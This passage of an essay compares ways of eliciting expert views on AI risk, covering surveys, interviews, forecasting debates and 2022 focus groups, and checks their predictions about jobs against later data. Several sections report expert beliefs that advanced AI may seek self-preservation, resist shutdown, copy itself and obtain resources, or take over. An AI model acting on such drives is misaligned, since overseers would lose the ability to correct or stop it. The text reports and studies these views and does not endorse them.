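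McLean's interviews now mainly record what specialists thought when GPT-4 was new. In 2026, Field, Douglas and Krueger published 25 interviews with a narrower focus on AI that automates AI research. Four of McLean's interviewees thought progress would probably become extremely fast once AI could do such research, and one thought this unlikely. A broad set of interviews can therefore identify a disagreement worth studying separately.

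### Surveys and the people who answer them

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied which beliefs lie behind the disagreement. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about a tenth responded. The 111 participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of the statements, shortened here, show where the professions differed.

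| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

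Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think it would have no goals of its own, anyone could switch it off, and talk of catastrophe was exaggerated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to have a drive for self-preservation and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

The averages suggest that the professions are less clearly divided. They differed little on whether advanced AI would try to preserve itself, but greatly on whether people could still turn it off. Many academics and engineers may expect AI to try to preserve itself but think this is manageable, or they may expect it only in the remote future. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, but a moderator could find out with one follow-up question.

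Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Sixty-three per cent of participants had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term means that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek certain things, such as its own survival, because they help it reach the goal. Among those familiar with another safety term, "scalable oversight", 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

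The causation may well be reversed, because people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts at random. Three warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed people's opinions. The experiment does not support the idea that sceptics would worry if they knew the arguments, though a few minutes' reading may be too little to change anyone's mind.

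The comparison between professions also needs caution. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that Field was taking part in. The safety researchers' published averages are all multiples of one-seventh, rounded to two decimal places, so they probably come from seven people, fewer than in the Budapest group.

The AI safety leaders whose anonymous answers some readers distrusted were an even more selective sample. The organisers of a private summit they attended surveyed them in February 2026, and 59 guests agreed to have their answers published. The median guest put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25 per cent. The mean was 34 per cent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The median guest also saw a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI able to take over more than 90 per cent of the jobs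 in the 2025 economy.

The 25 per cent figure is not a reliable guide to the opinion of AI experts in general, because people who consider the danger negligible seldom choose a career in preventing it. At least three quarters of the guests gave a figure of 14 per cent or more. In a far larger survey of conference authors that Field cites, only about 40 per cent of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 per cent. The questions differed, but the choice of guests surely explains part of the gap. One critic pointed out that the organisers had also given guests a reading list that promoted some of the priorities the guests later endorsed. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading it.

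The guests' comments again show that they interpreted the question differently. One would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction below 10 per cent, attributed the rest of their estimate to disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. An answer of "25 per cent" could therefore mean that a guest feared mass death or that they expected machines to govern tolerably well.

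### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

A survey can record a disagreement without showing why it persists. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why their disagreement persisted. All of the worried participants were specialists in the field, as were two of the sceptics. The other nine sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

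For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31. The project resembled a long focus group, except that the organisers recorded everyone's estimates before and after.

At the start, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1 per cent. At the end, the medians were 20 and 0.12 per cent. The debate contributed little even to this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they had done so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

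Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone did not explain their disagreement. The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events before 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. Yet learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

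The sceptics and the worried participants agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a great fall in population or very low well-being, and the median worried participant put the chance at 40 per cent. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon such harm might come, and about extinction in particular. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large animals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived.

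Saeri and colleagues suggest that this kind of organised debate might settle disagreements that their Delphi panel could not, but the 2023 debate gives little reason to expect that. It was useful mainly for identifying where participants disagreed. A good focus group does this too, though its participants seldom spend 80 hours each on the task.

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the predictions that 169 people had made in 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, so short-term accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group's forecasts of what will happen by 2100.

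The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in early answers, experts expected large effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed. In 2026 the institute repeated a question for the first time, asking again about AI's effect on society by 2040, as it had the previous summer (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). A later round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, added a question about the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population. That wording leaves much less room for interpretation than "catastrophic" or "disempowerment". Repeating questions also shows whether opinion is changing, which a single evening session cannot, though the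 researchers still have to ask people why they changed their minds.

### One question in six forms

All these studies touched on the possibility that people lose control of AI. The table shows how different the answers look.

| Method | What the researchers asked about | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Focus group, Budapest seniors | Dangers to humanity, then a closing thought | One participant's advice to make a cleverer machine see us as a friend |
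| Interviews, McLean | How AI might cause an existential catastrophe | At least 7 of 17 accepted the takeover story and at least 2 rejected it, with reasons |
| Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues | Harm by 2030 from AI that pursues its own goals | An average 17% chance of catastrophic harm, or 9% with mitigations, plus written comments |
| Survey, Field | Whether people can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% agreed |
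| Survey of summit guests | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | A median of 25% |
| Organised debate, 22 participants | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% in one group and 0.12% in the other, plus events that might narrow the gap |

The percentages are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The Delphi experts' 17 per cent is close to the worried debaters' 20 per cent, although the first covers five years and the second more than seventy. The Delphi experts were not necessarily more frightened, because their threshold was $100 billion or a million deaths, whereas the debaters were estimating the chance of extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless might count for the summit guests but not for the debaters.

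The Budapest answer is by far the least precise and would be of little use to a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety. The larger studies at least show that many specialists take the danger seriously and that more than a tiny minority are sceptical.

A focus group could reveal what the 35 per cent in Field's survey had in mind. One engineer may agree that people can always turn AI off because she pictures a chatbot in a data centre with a power switch. A second may disagree because he expects the AI to resist. A third may disagree because, as one Delphi participant said, society will come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI systems that nobody will dare to switch them off. The second and third engineers would give the same survey answer, but the second would want research into AI that doesn't resist being shut down, while the third would want hospitals and banks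 to be able to keep working without AI. In a group, this difference would probably emerge within minutes, because each would find the other's reason odd.

### A focus group before or after the numbers

Researchers can combine methods by holding a discussion before a survey to find out what to ask and how to word it. Field did something similar with existing interviews. Vael Gates, a researcher, had presented about a hundred AI experts with standard arguments about existential risk and recorded their reactions. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts, then turned the nine most common into survey statements. The statements therefore reflect what experts had said, but they leave out any objection that was rare or that those arguments did not provoke.

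Saeri and colleagues tested their questionnaire on six experts, who worked through it one at a time while thinking aloud. The experts objected that $10 billion was too low a threshold for financial catastrophe, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. This left a gap in the scale, because a loss of $50 billion was now neither "severe" nor "catastrophic".

Six people working separately missed some problems. One Delphi participant later objected to the word "cost-effective" in the definition of pragmatic mitigations, arguing that nobody limits nuclear safety to what is cheap. Saeri and colleagues also concede that experts may have imagined quite different policies. If the six had met and described the policies they were picturing, they would probably have noticed the differences. The researchers could then have named two or three policies, though this might have made the scenario too specific.

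The LEAP panel shows that even forecasting specialists can make mistakes with wording. The institute had to revise its first report after readers found an error in how it had presented one question. The question asked for a "metaprediction", a forecast of what others will judge to be true, which is easy to mistake for a forecast of the event itself. If five panel members had explained to each other what they thought they were predicting, the institute might have noticed this risk before publishing the report.

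A focus group can also follow a survey, to explain a surprising result. The summit guests leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, which is odd given their high estimates of the danger. Almost all of this came from guests who expected AGI after 2032. Readers online suggested that some guests may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more money for one problem means less for another, while others voted for more of everything. They also suggested that guests may have thought other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power, were more neglected.

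The organisers could test these guesses by inviting four guests who had answered "less" and four who had answered "more", if all eight agreed to share their answers with each other. Each would first explain in writing how they had understood the question. Eight people are too few to represent the 59, and their memories of why they chose an answer may be unreliable. But if six of them had assumed a fixed budget, the organisers could ask the question both ways in the next survey, showing each version to half the guests, to measure how much the wording affects the answers.

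## What the 2022 groups expected and what has happened since

The Budapest and Barcelona groups met in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so newspaper coverage of chatbots a year later couldn't have influenced what their members said. Comparing their remarks with later events therefore gives some idea of how much expert focus groups can anticipate.

### Which statements can events test?

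Some of the participants' statements predict specific events, so readers can check them. Others sound like predictions but are too vague for any event to prove them wrong. Many are value judgements about what people should do or accept.

| Statement | Who made it | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older workers with little training will be the clear losers | Seniors | Checkable | Statistics offices record employment by age and education |
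| Health care will be a leading field for AI, including diagnosis without a doctor | A student | Checkable | Hospitals know who or what makes a diagnosis |
| Virtual worlds will be popular | Seniors | Too vague | It names no number of users and no definition |
| AI will one day be cleverer than people | One senior | Too vague | Without a date, it can come true but never fail |
| Specialists should support only developments their grandchildren will respect | One senior | Value judgement | It concerns what people ought to do |
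| Military AI may break Asimov's laws under certain conditions | Seniors | Value judgement | It concerns what is acceptable |

Even the checkable statements need some interpretation. "Losers" could mean people who lose their jobs, their pay or their standing. Other statements combine a prediction with a value judgment. The seniors trusted that society would develop in a way that was good for the world overall, but two people could agree on every fact about 2032 and still disagree about whether that had happened.

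In 2022 the moderators asked about 2032, and less than half of that period had passed by December 2026. A prediction can come true early, but one that hasn't come true yet still may. In the published account, the seniors' remarks about jobs come before the question about 2032, so those predictions have no deadline.

### Older workers, young graduates and jobs

The seniors expected younger, better-educated people to adapt to AI and older workers with little training to lose out. The best evidence on the young comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that handles payroll for American employers. The study follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

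| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |
| Aged 35 to 49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |

For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in 2022, there were later 89. There would have been 110 if their numbers had kept pace with those of their peers, so the shortfall was 19 per cent. A year earlier it was 15 per cent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

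The seniors' economic reasoning holds up better than their prediction of who would lose work. They had said that companies replace workers once machines do the job more cheaply, and the American declines in employment occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to support their own work. But the seniors were thinking of factories and of people losing jobs they already held, whereas American employers mainly hired fewer young people.

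In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their paper, the three economists suggest that age might matter because generative AI is good at applying codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, but worse at replacing tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. New graduates have much more codified knowledge than tacit knowledge. Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár report one of the Budapest seniors as saying that data science and AI together guaranteed a secure living in the long run. So far, that seems more likely to hold for someone with the speaker's experience than for a beginner.

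Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. In firms they could follow from 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college-educated workers in each occupation reduced the difference to 9 points.

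That adjustment weakens the case that AI is responsible, but it doesn't make the seniors' expectation correct. Young people have still done worse in the occupations that employ many graduates, even if education explains half the gap.

The seniors' other claim, about older workers with little training, remains largely untested. Employment of people over 50 grew in the ADP sample, but it could still have fallen among those who left school early. The measure of exposure also concerns language models, whereas the seniors were thinking of industrial robots, which can replace workers such as welders whose jobs aren't threatened by chatbots.

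Evidence from other countries is mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT can't have caused any part of that decline that came before its release at the end of November 2022.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, a trade-press article on the research, gives the decline as 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in their total number of employees, so the figure does not mean that 75,000 jobs were destroyed.

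Statistics Canada, by contrast, found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The two results need not conflict, because any slowdown in hiring hurts young people first. Older workers can keep the jobs they have when firms stop recruiting, but new graduates still need someone to hire them.

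There is also no sign yet of the mass unemployment that the Budapest paper warned of in its conclusions. The American payroll records show no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and few firms have adopted AI on a large scale. It also cites a survey in which 62 per cent of French people thought AI put jobs at risk, so predicting job losses in general takes no special expertise.

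Overall, the seniors seem to have been too confident about educated young people. The evidence is strongest for people in their early twenties, and it could still change before 2032.

The five Budapest students were 20 to 28 years old in 2022 and expected that in ten years they would work in fields such as information security, military technology or national security and deal with AI every day. This prediction is among the easiest in either paper to check, since the researchers know who the students are and could ask them in 2032.

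### Virtual worlds, defence and rules

The seniors were certain that people would escape their troubles in virtual worlds, and the students imagined that in some decades people would struggle to tell virtual experiences from real ones. Neither discussion guide contains a question about virtual worlds, but Facebook had renamed itself Meta less than four months earlier to advertise its plans for a "metaverse". The groups may have been reflecting what was in the news that winter.

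Whether the seniors were right depends partly on what counts as a virtual world. Online games with avatars were already popular in 2022, so if they count, the prediction was true when the seniors made it. If only worlds that people enter with a headset count, the audience is much smaller, and someone would have to decide how many users make a world "popular". Even then, nobody could tell from user counts whether people came to escape their troubles or to play with friends. The seniors' expectation that many older people would stay away is easier to test, because a survey can compare age groups.

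The seniors also expected AI to advance faster than average in security, including the armed forces, and in any product that would earn its developers a great deal of money. Most heavy spending on technology is for security or profit, so this prediction excludes very little. It is also hard to test. Without a common measure of speed, progress in target recognition is difficult to compare with progress in reading X-rays, and armies keep their best systems secret. Defence budgets are easier to compare, but they measure effort rather than progress.

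One senior claimed that no punishment will deter malicious developers. Known cases of misuse can't show whether this is true, because they all involve people whom the law failed to deter. People who considered building a fraud tool but decided against it because of the penalty don't appear in any record. A long list of AI crimes is therefore compatible with the senior's view, but also with the view that penalties prevent most such crimes. A better test would compare the same kind of misuse before and after a country introduced a penalty, or in similar countries with and without one.

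Angulo Bahón and colleagues wrote in their Barcelona paper that the European Union would probably be the first to enact AI legislation. China's binding rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and the EU's much broader AI Act entered into force a year later. Whether the prediction was right depends on whether "legislation" includes regulations issued by government agencies, such as China's.

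### The students' mathematics app

Some of the Budapest students used an app that solved mathematics problems, but accepted its answer only when it matched their own. This was a rule for using the software of 2022. Later progress can't prove it wrong, because it wasn't a prediction, but that progress does show how quickly such a rule can become outdated.

Suppose a student gets 80 per cent of exercises right and an app gets 60 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated and never produce the same wrong answer. When the two disagree, the student is right 62 per cent of the time and the app 23 per cent, so she should keep her own answer. If the app improves to 98 per cent and she still keeps her own answer, she will reject the correct one in 91 per cent of their disagreements.

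By 2026, AI had also solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. The students' rule does not work for these problems because there was no human solution to compare with the AI's.

The students were right to want a check that did not require trusting the app, and mathematics often provides one. If the app says the solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 are 2 and 3, and a student has found 1 and 6, she can put each number into the equation. Using 2 gives 4 − 10 + 6 = 0, but using 1 gives 1 − 5 + 6 = 2, so her answer is wrong. For a long proof, a separate program can check every step. There is no such check for most of the questions the Budapest groups discussed, such as whether a decision is humane.

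### What the published accounts do not mention

None of the papers on the Budapest and Barcelona groups reports that participants discussed:

- general-purpose language models, meaning single systems that can write, translate, program and answer questions;
- copyright in the material from which AI learns;
- a shortage of first jobs for young graduates.

Language models were already known in 2022. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to developers since 2020. Angulo Bahón and colleagues mention AI that creates realistic text, speech and video only in their introduction.

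Some remarks come close to anticipating ChatGPT. The seniors had encountered AI in personal assistants and personalised teaching. Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár report that the students mentioned software that turns speech into text and a virtual nanny that talks to children. The students also thought that machines might one day teach and develop other machines, which is roughly the subject of the interviews Field and colleagues published in 2026. But nothing in these remarks suggests that one program would soon do all these things for anyone with a browser.

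The Barcelona participants complained of a wide gap between what AI could do and what people said it might do, and wanted the mass media to separate the two clearly. This may be why they didn't speculate themselves. Their complaint may have been fair in early 2022, but their advice was risky for planning, because a public debate confined to existing uses would have left people unprepared for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November.

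Some of the experts may still have thought of language models. At 120 words a minute, the senior group's 125-minute discussion would have run to about 15,000 words, while the published results fill about five pages. The researchers decided what to keep and had no recording to consult. If one expert had described GPT-3 for thirty seconds and the others had moved on, the remark could easily have been lost or grouped under "personal assistants".

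The papers' treatment of inequality shows how hard it is to be sure what the groups left out. In the first part of the study, Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár state that the seniors did not mention the danger of tension from growing social inequality. That is better evidence than if the paper had simply omitted the topic, because the researchers had evidently considered it. But in the second part, they list growing inequality among the risks that the focus groups had explained in detail. Perhaps the students raised it, though the account of their session doesn't say so.

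The students allowed an audio recording, so if the researchers kept it, someone could listen for any mention of language models. For the seniors, the only remaining sources are private notes and memories from 2022.

### One expectation rewritten as a forecast

The seniors' prediction about older workers would have been much easier to check if the moderators had asked for a date, a measure and a probability. The result might have looked like this:

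There is a 30 per cent chance that the employment rate of Hungarians aged 55 to 64 who did not finish upper secondary school will be at least five percentage points lower in Eurostat's annual figures for 2031 than in those for 2021.

The probability is invented, because nobody asked the seniors for one. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes employment rates by age and education, so the same group could meet in 2032 and look up the answer.

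The rewritten version would have exposed disagreement, because eight people can all agree on "clear losers" while their private estimates range from 10 to 90 per cent. It would also have let the researchers score each answer, for example with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. An expert who said 30 per cent would score 0.09 if the rate did not fall that far and 0.49 if it did.

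But the forecast leaves out much of what the seniors meant. They were talking about workers who could not or would not learn another trade, and employment statistics don't measure willingness to learn. The forecast also omits their concern that the social insurance system would have to support these people. The five-point threshold is arbitrary, and a fall of 4.9 points would count as no fall. Because the forecast doesn't mention AI, a change in the pension age could move the employment rate by several points, and the seniors would get credit or blame for something they had not discussed.

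A moderator can use both versions by asking for written probabilities after the group has discussed who will lose and why.

### Why a few hits and misses give no accuracy rate

A percentage score for the 2022 groups would mean very little, even with clear rules such as one hit for the economic reasoning and one miss for the educated young. The score would depend on which statements someone chose to count. The researchers had already selected what to publish, and anyone who scores the statements in 2026 knows which ones look prescient.

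The number of predictions also depends on how the scorer divides up the statements. Suppose three of six statements have come true, a score of 50 per cent. If one of the three is that AI will change factories, offices and hospitals, a generous scorer can count it as three correct predictions, which raises the score to five out of eight, or 63 per cent.

A simple count also gives easy and hard predictions the same weight. The seniors thought it almost certain that AI would advance in every area of life, because it had been prominent for ten to fifteen years. They were probably right, but this prediction only required extending a trend. Someone who predicted in 2022 that young people, but not their older colleagues, would lose ground in office jobs would have deserved far more credit.

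Six predictions, even ideal ones, are too few to show how accurate the group is. If four of six independent predictions came true, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the group's long-run accuracy would run from 22 to 96 per cent, which is consistent with both very poor and excellent forecasting. The real uncertainty is greater, because predictions from one conversation are not independent.
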